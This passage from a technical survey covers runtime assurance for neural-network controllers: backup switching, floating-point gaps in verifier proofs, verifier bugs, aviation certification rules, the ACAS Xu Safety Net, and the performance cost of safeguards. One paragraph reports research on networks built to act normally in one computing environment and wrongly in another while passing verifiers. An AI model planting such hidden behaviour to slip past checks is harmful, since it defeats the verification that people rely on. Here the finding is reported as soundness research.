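$$V(x) \le \alpha c,$$

where $\alpha$ is now a fixed number between 0 and 1. The backup thus has to bring the plant well inside the region before it gives up control, so a small disturbance is unlikely to trigger another switch. In simulation, values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 made no systematic difference, probably because the full safe set was much larger than this region.

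Barrier-function filters can chatter too. Near the edge of the safe set, small changes in the state can turn a constraint on and off many times a second, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the actuators. Some designers blend the two controllers' actions to smooth the handover, but a blend of two safe actions can be unsafe. For example, if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their actions sends the vehicle straight into it.

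### Safe sets that depend on the conditions

A safe set for all conditions has to allow for the worst of them. On a road that is sometimes wet, the monitor would always have to use 20.4 m, even when the road is dry. If it had a guarantee that the road would stay dry until the vehicle stopped, it could use 17.35 m.

Jäger and colleagues' 2026 design does this for a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of its planned path. The robot's safe set depends on the path's curvature. Before deployment, a program divides the possible curvatures into ranges and computes a safe set for each. During operation, the monitor finds every range the robot could meet while recovering and requires the robot's state to lie in all of their safe sets. This is still cautious, but less so than allowing for every possible curvature.

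The robot also has two backups, which follow the path at 1 and 1.5 m/s. The slower one can recover from more states, and the faster one usually recovers sooner. The monitor can start a recovery with the slower backup and switch to the faster one when the robot enters the faster backup's safe set. The program took about 100 minutes to analyse each candidate backup on a laptop.

The researchers then made the unverified controller steer the wrong way and measured how far the robot strayed. In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one 0.05-second step ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 m of its path in all 4,000 runs. The table shows the largest deviations on circular paths, both in a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise and on the physical robot.

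| Prediction | Realistic simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The equations behind the proof left out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. Predicting further ahead made up for this by switching to the backup earlier, but the researchers chose the 15 steps by experiment, so the proof does not guarantee that they are enough. Ten steps were enough in simulation but not on the real robot, so a designer who relied on simulation alone would have been misled.

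All the violations at ten steps happened when the robot could use both backups. With either backup alone, it stayed within 1 m. The second backup gave the unverified controller more freedom but also added a handover that could go wrong.

In a final test on an urban track, the unverified controller was a neural network trained to copy a human driver. With predictions 12 steps ahead, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 m from its path, and the monitor intervened about once per run. This is encouraging, but the test had only three runs.

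### When the backup cannot save the plant

Some plants have no safe state to fall back to. A delivery robot can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Auto GCAS works because climbing takes the aircraft away from the ground, though a climb could also take it towards another aircraft. Lockheed Martin and the US government have therefore developed a companion system to prevent mid-air collisions and combined it with Auto GCAS. If no backup can keep the plant safe when it starts from a normal operating state, those states lie outside $S_b$, and the monitor can never let the unverified controller run there.

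If the monitor and the unverified controller share a sensor, one sensor error can make both fail. If the vehicle's sensor overstates the distance to the obstacle by 3 m, the unverified controller drives too close and the monitor switches too late. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. An error in either could make a dangerous path look safe.

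Separating the neural network's software from the backup's helps with other faults. Nesti and colleagues run their neural network under Linux in one virtual machine, and the monitor, backup, sensing and actuation in another. A small program called a hypervisor keeps the two apart on the same chip. If the network crashes, responds late or comes under cyberattack, the backup can still take over. But both sides receive the same sensor data, so this separation doesn't protect against a faulty sensor.

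The monitor itself may be harder to verify than its designers expected. Nesti and colleagues had no equations covering every dangerous situation for a rover with a camera and a laser scanner, so they used limits on speed and distance from obstacles. These limits are easy to check during operation, but checking them does not prove that the backup can succeed from every state they allow.

Jäger and colleagues' monitor has equations, but it also has to estimate how sharply the path bends. An estimate based on many points along the path can miss a sudden bend, so the monitor may switch too late. An estimate based on few points reacts to noise and causes needless switches. The monitor's running time averaged 0.028 milliseconds but once reached 4.13 milliseconds. Both times fit easily into the robot's 50-millisecond control period, but the longest time measured in a test is not a proved upper limit.

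## Errors between the proof and the running system

On the wet road, the proof failed because the plant model was wrong. A proof can also fail with a perfect plant model if the installed computer calculates a slightly different function from the one the verifier analysed, or if the verifier's analysis contains an error.

### Real numbers and 32-bit numbers

Most network verifiers treat weights and scores as real numbers with unlimited digits. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume this. Computers usually run networks in 32-bit floating point, which keeps 24 significant binary digits of each number and rounds after every operation. Whole numbers fit exactly up to $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216. The next one doesn't fit and rounds back down, so in 32-bit arithmetic

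$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1.$$

Suppose a unit adds these three numbers, and the property is that its output is at least 0.5. The property holds in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic whether it holds depends on the order of the additions.

Ordinary-sized numbers can cause errors too. Some networks replace ReLU with SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, which in real arithmetic never falls as $x$ rises. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show that it can fall in 32-bit arithmetic. An input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are $2^{-20}$ apart, and the larger input is three of these steps above 15. Adding 1 takes the denominator past 16, where the spacing doubles, so the three extra steps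 round up to four. With the numerator three steps larger, the quotient falls if the denominator grows by more than 3.2 steps.

The order of additions is hard to determine. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found that it changed with the software library, the processor and the number of inputs processed together. According to *TAO* (2025), results also change when operations are merged for speed or scheduled differently, and software that forces reproducible results runs slower and requires more engineering effort. ONNX, the usual file format for networks, need not specify an order of operations. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence with no mathematical definition.

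### How often rounding matters

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradicted the proofs of two verifiers. Both verifiers were exact, so their proofs had no slack to absorb rounding errors. Murray asked whether a more cautious method would be safe. This method certifies that a classifier's answer stays the same for every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ if

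$$m > L\varepsilon,$$

where $m$ is the top score's lead over a rival and $L$ is a limit on how fast that lead can change. $L$ is usually an overestimate, which leaves some slack.

Rounding errors can make a running network violate a certificate that holds in exact arithmetic. Murray tested a certifier that calculates in exact fractions and whose own code has been formally verified, and still found pairs of images within the certified distance that the 32-bit network classified differently. These distances were tiny, between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the distances researchers normally use, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no such pairs for three normally trained networks. After Murray altered the networks' weights to magnify rounding errors, the search did find such pairs. It refuted 7.9% of the certificates for the worst of the three networks, although the alteration had reduced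 that network's ordinary accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Rounding is probably a minor risk for a small network that the designer trained in-house. For a controller like ACAS Xu, a small error changes the advisory only where two scores nearly tie. The risk is greater when the weights come from someone else. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally in one computing environment and wrongly in another, and every verifier they tested passed some of them. A verifier that assumes real arithmetic cannot distinguish these networks from harmless ones.

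### Verifying the program instead of the network

An engineer could avoid the problem by verifying the C program that runs on the controller. General-purpose software verifiers can do this in principle, because they already model floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs that range from single functions to networks with 170,000 weights. Each program comes with a property to check and an expected answer, which is "safe" for 450 programs and "unsafe" for 462. For many of the simplest programs, the researchers found the answer by trying every possible 32-bit input. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

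| Verifier | Right answers | False alarms | False proofs | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools answered 11% of the programs correctly and 3% incorrectly. PeSCo made the most serious errors, because ten of its 34 "safe" verdicts were for unsafe programs. The tools did worse on average on the 296 programs based on controllers, which are networks trained to balance a pole, rejoin an aircraft formation or dock a spacecraft. These networks have a few hundred units each, like an ACAS Xu network. CBMC solved 80 of the programs, and the other seven tools solved none. The tools did better on single layers, averaging 42% correct, so an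 engineer could use them to check individual parts of the code.

Many of the programs call standard mathematical functions, such as the exponential, that the verifiers don't fully support. When Manino and colleagues supplied C code for these functions, nearly all the wrong answers from CBMC and Pinaka on those programs disappeared. But CPAChecker and PeSCo, which had mostly given no answer before, then gave mostly wrong answers.

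A tool's results can also change from year to year. Older versions of ESBMC gave up to 295 wrong answers on the same programs because of a bug in the implementation of one of its algorithms. The developers discovered it only when an earlier version of the benchmark came out. The 2024 version, shown in the table, made no errors. The 2025 version solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 and got none wrong.

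### When the verifier is wrong

Specialised network verifiers make mistakes too. In VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT answered 2,637 instances correctly. The error counts combine false proofs with reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample, so they don't show how many unsafe networks a tool declared safe.

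Some disagreements between tools result from tolerances. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's limits by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it with an input just outside the permitted range, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to be strictly within the range, and the organisers ran the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output missed the condition for a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the organisers no longer used its answer to penalise tools that had proved the property, so contradictory answers could still both earn points.

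The competition usually has no answer key. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof goes unnoticed. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, therefore built 225 problems whose answers they knew in advance. One of their constructions starts with

$$t + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - b),$$

which equals $t$ for every $x$ between $a$ and $b$. If this feeds into another network, however large, the final output is constant over that range, and running the network once reveals what it is. A verifier that doesn't recognise this may have to work through the whole network.

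Every property in the set is true, so any reported violation is a false alarm. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, raised five false alarms, NeuralSAT raised two, and nnenum raised one. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT raised none. Many of the false alarms came from problems with almost no margin, where numerical tolerances matter most.

Testing a verifier only on true properties can't reveal whether it will "prove" false ones. When Troxell and colleagues also tested properties they knew to be false, they found a serious bug in a popular verifier, which they don't name. The bug affected properties that a network can violate in several ways. For example, a network may be required to advise "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is far away. It violates this property if any of the other four advisories gets the best score, so the verifier has to rule out all four. Under certain settings, the faulty verifier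 reported only the result for the last advisory it checked. If a weak left turn could get the best score but the last advisory could not, the verifier reported the property as proved. The developers have since fixed the bug.

Running a second verifier can catch such errors. *DelBugV* (2023) explains that a disagreement between two verifiers can be settled by running the network on the counterexample that one of them reports. If the output violates the property, the tool that claimed a proof is wrong. A second verifier doesn't help if both tools make the same mistake, which is more likely if they share code.

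### Remedies and what they cost

A verifier can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, as PyRAT does, so that its own rounding never makes a range too narrow. With this outward rounding, the range contains the exact real-number result, but it may not contain the output of the installed network. For example, if the verifier adds $1 + 1 + 2^{24} - 2^{24}$ from left to right, every step is exact and it reports a range containing only 2. If the installed computer adds $2^{24}$ first, both 1s are lost to rounding and the answer is 0. Szász and colleagues prove that the limits cover the installed network if the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules. In this example, following the installed order gives a range from 0 to 4. For the proof to apply, the designer also has to fix the order of operations on the installed computer.

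Allowing for 32-bit rounding can also make many true properties unprovable. On a set of clothing images, GPUPoly, a verifier that accounts for rounding at each multiplication, certified and correctly classified 49% of images under real arithmetic but only 17% under a lenient allowance for 32-bit rounding. Murray proposes a cheaper test,

$$m > L\varepsilon + E,$$

where $E$ is a proved limit on how much rounding can reduce the lead, at the original input or any other input within $\varepsilon$. On the same images, the share fell only from 79.5% to 78.5%. On small colour photographs it fell from 36% to 17%, though measurements from a more precise run of the network brought it back up to 27.5%. With 64-bit arithmetic, neither method lost anything. A network as small as those for ACAS Xu can probably afford 64-bit arithmetic, which may make this the simplest remedy, although the proof still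 has to include the rounding limit.

**Verifying the quantised network.** Quantising a network means storing its numbers in a coarser format. In fixed-point arithmetic, every number is a whole multiple of one small step, so the order of additions doesn't affect the result unless a sum exceeds the format's largest number. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) explains that this format is also easier to analyse because each digit of a sum depends only on the matching digits and a carry, whereas floating-point numbers must first be aligned. A proof about the original network doesn't apply to the quantised one, so the designer must verify the quantised network itself. The coarser numbers may also reduce performance.

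If the inputs come from a finite grid, a program can run the installed code on every one. This covers rounding, operation order and compiler effects together, provided that the same input always gives the same output. A function of one 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which is few enough to test. Five such inputs have about $10^{48}$ combinations, which is too many, so the controller has to round the inputs first, as in Bak and Tran's method.

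**Checking the proof.** *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) judges that verifying a mature verifier directly would be close to infeasible because it is large and complex. The verifier can instead write out its proof for a much simpler program to check. For the two-unit network used earlier to explain Reluplex, the proof could list the two cases, $x \ge 0$ and $x \le 0$, with the limit $y \le 1$ in each. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the limits hold, regardless of how the verifier found them.

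Researchers have built a checker of this kind that is itself formally verified, but few network verifiers can produce proofs, and the proofs can be very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports average reductions of 37 to 82% in proof size and 30 to 88% in checking time. Many fast verifiers analyse a simplified network in place of the original, a step that existing proof formats don't support. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes splitting the proof into one part showing that the property holds for the simplified network and another showing that the simplified network covers everything the original can do. Ladner and colleagues hope that VNN-COMP will eventually require proofs.

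A checked proof may still be about real numbers rather than the floating-point numbers that the program uses, as with the certifier that Murray refuted. Murray's replacement has a different gap, because a proof assistant has checked its theory but not the Python program that applies it.

### What to ask of a proof

- Which network file did the verifier read? Ask for a checksum of that file and a record of every conversion between it and the installed code. When Manino and colleagues translated 208 properties with known counterexamples into C, the counterexamples for two of them no longer worked.
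- Which arithmetic does the theorem cover? The answer should give the number format, the order of operations, the software library and the processor. If the theorem is about real numbers, ask for a proved limit on the rounding error and a margin larger than that limit.
- Which version of the verifier produced the result, and with which settings? Ask how that version, with those settings, performs on problems with known answers, including properties that are false.
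- Which independent check confirmed it? A proof that a separate checker has accepted is the strongest answer. Failing that, ask for the same result from a verifier that shares no code with the first.

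## Meeting aviation approval rules with a network and a table of its errors

A safety proof for an aircraft controller also has to satisfy an aviation authority. Under development assurance, engineers trace each piece of ordinary flight software to a requirement, but nobody can do this for the weights of a neural network. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE describe this as the gap their joint standard for learned components has to fill.

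### What EASA asks for

The most detailed guidance comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, introduces "learning assurance". EASA defines this as planned work that gives enough confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, and that it copes with new and adverse inputs.

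Ordinary development follows a V shape, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests at each level. EASA's version is a W, because developers verify a learned component twice:

1. Write the component's requirements and define its operational design domain.
2. Collect and check the data, and divide it into independent sets for training, tuning and testing.
3. Choose a model and a training method, and train the model.
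4. Verify the trained model. This is the middle peak of the W.
5. Convert the model into the form that will run on the aircraft.
6. Verify that version too, then integrate it and check it against the requirements.

The second verification matters because, as the rounding examples showed, an installed network can behave differently from the one that developers trained.

Proof is most useful for EASA's objective LM-04, which requires a numerical limit on how much worse the model may perform on inputs outside its training data. The usual evidence is statistical. By the same arithmetic as for failure-free flight hours, three million random states without an error support an error rate of at most about one in a million. At one advisory a second, that still allows a wrong advisory about every 12 days of continuous encounters. EASA acknowledges that limits from statistical learning theory are often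 too loose for large networks. A proof, or a check of every possible input, gives an exact answer instead of an estimate.

EASA also observes that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards AI built from explicit knowledge.

### How critical a learned component may be

Aircraft developers give each item of software or hardware an assurance level, from A if its failure could be catastrophic to E if its failure would not affect safety. In Issue 02, EASA says it will initially accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, only at level C or below. For unsupervised learning, which has no such answers, the limit is level D. EASA says it set these limits because it has little operating experience to draw on and nobody has yet settled how to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the top levels.

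The draft SAE and EUROCAE standard has the same level C limit for aircraft as EASA, but its limit for ground-based air traffic control systems is one step higher than EASA's.

Research demonstrations have also stopped at level C. Christensen and colleagues cite a runway-sign classifier as one of the few learned systems shown to be compatible with conventional assurance at that level. Approvals are likely to start with modest functions. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expects the first approved system to be a runway-overrun alerting system, followed by traffic detection.

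Issue 02 leaves reinforcement learning for later, and the first issue of the draft standard covers only supervised learning that ends before the component enters service. The ACAS Xu networks count as supervised learning because they learned from a table of known answers, but the assurance level they need is a problem. A wrong advisory can cause a collision, so a collision-avoidance network would probably need level A or B.

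### Where the rules stood in late 2026

None of these documents is a finished set of binding rules. EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance, although it may apply the objectives to individual certification projects. In June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a human may not be present (EASA, 2026). The comment period ended on 12 August, but EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still listed the document as "Proposed Issue 3" in early December.

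EASA is developing formal rules separately. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such requirements.

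The joint standard, ARP6983 at SAE (AS6983 in older papers) and ED-324 at EUROCAE, is late. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) presents it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the target date has moved from December 2025 to June 2026 and then to 31 December 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft. The group plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

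The FAA has published less. Its 31-page roadmap sets out principles and plans, and AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) describes it as a first iteration. One principle is to use existing civil aviation processes, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The FAA acknowledged then that the industry had no method for assuring the safety of AI, as Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance* reports. Two years later, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still found uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence, and gave collision avoidance as an example.

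### How a Safety Net works

A Safety Net is designed to meet these rules by removing the network's errors instead of estimating how many there are. It keeps the compressed network and adds a small table of the inputs on which the network is wrong. The computer checks the table first and runs the network only if the input is not listed.

Suppose the original table covers four distances. It advises a turn at 1,000 and 2,000 feet, and "clear of conflict" at 3,000 and 4,000. A network trained on these four answers advises a turn at any distance below 3,400 feet. A program runs the network at all four distances, finds one mistake, and stores "3,000 feet: clear of conflict". The combined system then matches the original table at all four distances. If the network always advised a turn, the program would store two exceptions instead of one, and the combined system would still match the table.

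Damour, De Grancey and colleagues introduced the design in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). According to Christensen and colleagues, Damour's team checked the network over boxes instead of at points, dividing the state space into 304,000 boxes with edges at the original table's grid values. For each box, they tried to prove that every advisory the network could give was consistent with that table. They started with a fast method based on bounding lines, then used Reluplex and another exact solver on the boxes that method left undecided. Any box without a proof went into the small table.

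That study covered a single time to loss of vertical separation (zero seconds) and a single speed for each aircraft. The networks agreed with the table in about 95 to 96% of cases. The networks took up 122 to 218 megabytes, and the tables of exceptions took up 39 to 162 kilobytes.

In 2022, *Toward the Certification of Safety-Related Systems Using ML Techniques*, by Gabreau and colleagues, turned the design into a certification argument, mainly by treating the original table as the specification. Checking that the component matches the entire table then amounts to checking it against its requirements for every input.

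### The German Aerospace Center study

In 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built Safety Nets for all of HCAS and VCAS and released the code. They ran each network at every grid point and stored every wrong answer. The table gives their results, except for the last row, which is a simple calculation. One MiB is about 1.05 million bytes.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
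| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers and units per layer | 3 × 100 | 5 × 100 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the error tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain table with one byte per grid point | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Both systems fit in the flight computer's 512 megabytes. On a workstation processor, HCAS took 20 microseconds on average to produce an answer, and VCAS took 46. An aircraft computer would be slower, but the aircraft needs only one answer per second, which leaves a large margin.

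The researchers compared networks with 2 to 7 hidden layers and 25 to 200 units per layer, training each design five times. The best range was 3 to 5 layers of about 50 to 100 units. Deeper networks usually made more errors. Wider ones did no better on average, and their results varied more between training runs.

The choice of what to learn mattered more. A network can learn the scores of all the advisories or only which advisory is best. Learning only which is best cut the typical share of points stored in the table by at least a factor of ten, especially in small networks. This loses nothing at the grid points, because the system never uses the other scores there.

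Christensen and colleagues trained and tested each network on the same data. This would normally be a serious mistake, and EASA expects three independent data sets, because a network can memorise its training examples and fail on new ones. They argue that memorising is the aim here, since the grid contains every input the network will ever receive. The argument is sound as long as the installed system rounds every input to the grid.

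### Why a better network only saves memory

The total size of a Safety Net is

$$W + e\,N\,b,$$

where $W$ is the size of the networks, $N$ the number of grid points, $e$ the share the networks get wrong, and $b$ the number of bytes for each stored exception. Better training lowers $e$ and shrinks the error table. It does not change the agreement with the original table, because the program stores every error, however many there are. The designer can therefore choose the network for its size alone, without trading accuracy against safety.

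The HCAS networks get about 7,500 points wrong, and the VCAS networks about 810,000. The VCAS errors may be concentrated in a few of its nine networks, because the typical VCAS network in the design comparison made far fewer errors than the typical HCAS one. Christensen and colleagues expect that tuning each network separately would help VCAS most. They store each VCAS exception in about 280 bytes, although 17 would be enough. They estimate that a compact format would cut the VCAS total to about 20 MiB.

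The reported reductions are almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. But they are measured against the 4 GiB that a table for ACAS X would need, and HCAS and VCAS are much smaller systems. A fairer comparison is with a plain table that stores only the best advisory at each grid point, which is all that a Safety Net reproduces. With one byte per point, this table is smaller than the Safety Net for both systems. Even against the compact VCAS version, a plain table that packs two advisories into each byte would need only about 17 MiB. It would also contain no machine learning, so an applicant could avoid the rules for learned components.

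The network starts to save memory on larger tables, where its own size matters less. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full ACAS Xu has about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, for example, while the standard covers speeds from zero to 600 knots. At one byte per state, each part would take 1.2 gigabytes. If the networks still got only 0.35% of states wrong, and each error took 21 bytes to store, the error table for each part would need 88 megabytes.

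That is a large saving, but 40 such parts would still take 3.5 gigabytes. Storing each state as a single four-byte number would reduce this to about 840 megabytes, which is still more memory than the flight computer has. The networks might also make more errors on a more complicated table. Christensen and colleagues accept that a full-scale Safety Net would be considerably larger than theirs, and present their work as a demonstration of the method. Computing time is less of an obstacle, since checking 1.2 billion states at the HCAS speed would take about seven hours.

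### Between the grid points

The 100% agreement holds only at grid points. During a flight, the aircraft's state is almost always between them. The Safety Net rounds the state to the nearest grid point, while the original table uses interpolation, averaging the scores of the neighbouring points weighted by how close they are.

The two methods can give different advice. Suppose the score for turning is 4 points ahead of "clear of conflict" at 2,000 feet and 1 point behind at 3,000. With interpolation, the lead falls steadily and reaches zero at 2,800 feet, so the table's advice at 2,600 feet is to turn. The Safety Net rounds 2,600 to 3,000 and gives "clear of conflict".

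The HCAS grid is coarse enough for this to matter. Its last three distances are 40,000, 48,000 and 56,000 feet, so rounding can change the distance by up to 4,000 feet. The angles are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees, which at 48,000 feet moves the intruder almost 3,800 feet sideways. The grid is finer at close range, but between 2,000 and 3,000 feet the distance can still be wrong by 500 feet. That equals the radius of the collision zone and is four times the largest shift in either direction on Bak and Tran's finer grid.

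The boxes that Damour and colleagues use avoid this problem because each proof covers all the states inside a box. But checking a box requires a verifier, while checking a point requires only one run of the network. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their method to continuous regions for later work.

### A perfect copy of an imperfect table

A Safety Net reproduces any faults in the original table, such as those described earlier for ACAS Xa. EASA's process covers such faults because applicants must also show that their requirements are correct and complete, and a Safety Net provides no evidence of this.

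The table interpolates in developers' simulated encounters, so the results do not automatically apply to a Safety Net, which rounds. A developer would have to rerun the simulations with the finished Safety Net. Bak and Tran's backward search is another option, since a Safety Net also gives a single advisory for each rounded state.

### How much of EASA's list it covers

Christensen and colleagues match the Safety Net to 11 of EASA's objectives, some of which it only partly addresses. The table lists the main objectives, and its last column gives what an applicant would still have to show.

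| Objective | What EASA asks for | What the Safety Net provides | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | A limit on errors with new inputs | No errors at any grid point | Evidence for states between grid points |
| LM-10 | A check of the trained model against its requirements | A comparison with the table at every grid point | Evidence that the table prevents collisions |
| LM-13 | Robustness in adverse conditions | A range check that detects inputs outside the grid | A safe response to those inputs, and an allowance for sensor errors |
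| IMP-11 | A check of the installed model against its requirements | The same comparison, if repeated on the installed version | Results from the aircraft's own computer |

The last row can be completed by repeating the check on the installed version, which would catch any new errors caused by rounding differences. Checking all 36.5 million VCAS points would take about half an hour at the workstation's speed, so the check is practical even on a computer a hundred times slower.

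Proposed Issue 03 splits LM-04 into two parts. The first requires a limit on errors before the model is tested, and the second requires confirmation afterwards. The check of every grid point satisfies the second part. Christensen and colleagues concede that, for large networks, statistical limits are still too loose to satisfy the first part, so an applicant would have to agree with EASA on other evidence.

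The assurance level remains the main obstacle. Issue 02 limits any learned item to level C, however thoroughly its developers have checked it. EASA also rules out lowering the level of an item inside a learned component, so an applicant probably could not use the error table to justify a weaker standard for the network. A Safety Net for collision avoidance could therefore meet many of EASA's technical objectives and still be too critical for EASA to accept.

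## Measuring the performance cost and deciding whether to pay it

At its grid points, a Safety Net gives the same advice as the original table, so its main drawback there is the memory it needs. Most other provable designs change what the controller does, so designers need to know how much performance they lose. This loss is the gap in performance between the best controller a team can build without the guarantee and the best one it can build with the guarantee, given the same task and effort. Published comparisons often measure something other than this gap.

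### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning from their original code. They found that some studies gave the safe method easier starting states. Some let the ordinary method continue after a crash, so it also had to learn to recover from situations that no real vehicle survives. Others tuned the training settings for the safe method but left the ordinary method at its defaults. When Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

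All three practices understate how much performance is lost by requiring a guarantee. A fair test uses the same task, starting states, training budget and tuning for both methods. It also repeats the training with several random seeds, because the same method can succeed with one seed and fail with another.

The override rate matters here too. If the safeguard changes most of the controller's actions, the score mostly reflects the safeguard's performance.

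### Docking a satellite with and without a safeguard

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers to balance a pendulum or dock a satellite in two or three dimensions. They used two learning algorithms, four kinds of runtime assurance and ten random seeds for each setup. They then tested each controller 100 times with runtime assurance on and 100 times with it off.

The table shows two-dimensional docking with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. The safeguard enforces a speed limit that falls as the satellite approaches its target. It switches to a backup when the satellite is about to leave a precomputed safe set.

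| Training setup | Docked, safeguard on | Docked, safeguard off | Interventions per run, on | Violations per run, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard, no penalty | 59.6% | 47.4% | 269 | 132 |
| No safeguard, penalty for violations | 67.2% | 68.3% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Safeguard, no penalty | 85.3% | 83.2% | 242 | 155 |
| Safeguard, penalty for interventions | 88.2% | 89.2% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Safeguard, learning from the corrected action | 0% | 0% | 371 | 18 |

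The safeguard did not visibly reduce performance here, as long as the controller learned from its own actions and not the corrected ones. The 21-point advantage over the penalty alone is less certain than it looks, because each setup has only ten controllers and one that never docks lowers the average by up to ten points. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two setups with penalties reached similar levels, and across all their experiments they found the penalty without a safeguard the most effective.

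The reward scores would have been a misleading measure of the performance cost because they subtract at least 0.1 for every violation. With the safeguard off, the controller trained with neither safeguard nor penalty averaged −19.6, while the one trained with a penalty for violations averaged 1.7, but these deductions account for at least 13 points of the difference. A designer should report docking success and safety violations separately.

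Some controllers came to depend on their safeguard. Controllers trained without a penalty docked in 92% of runs with a different safeguard, which simulates the backup during operation, but in only 34% with that safeguard switched off.

The results for SAC, the other learning algorithm, in the same docking task don't measure how much a safeguard reduces performance, because no SAC setup succeeded in more than 6% of runs, with or without a safeguard. The task's designers had chosen its rewards with PPO in mind.

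### How the training setup changes the measured cost

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski et al., 2022) compared several safeguards, all using the same safe set, on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. Some replaced an unsafe action with a safe one, some moved it to the nearest safe action, and some offered the controller only safe actions. The study covered five learning algorithms with ten seeds each. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

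With a version of PPO that picks from a fixed list of actions, the ordinary controller scored −0.11 and had no violations. The safeguarded controllers all used the same safe set. The best of them also scored −0.11, while the others ranged from −0.13 to −0.44, which is four times as bad as the ordinary controller's score. In the worst case, the safeguard changed 74% of the controller's actions.

With two other algorithms, every safeguarded controller outperformed the ordinary one. But the ordinary controllers had probably not learned the task, since they scored −0.86 and −0.90, with violation rates of 94% and 95%. Outperforming them is therefore weak evidence that the guarantee does not reduce performance.

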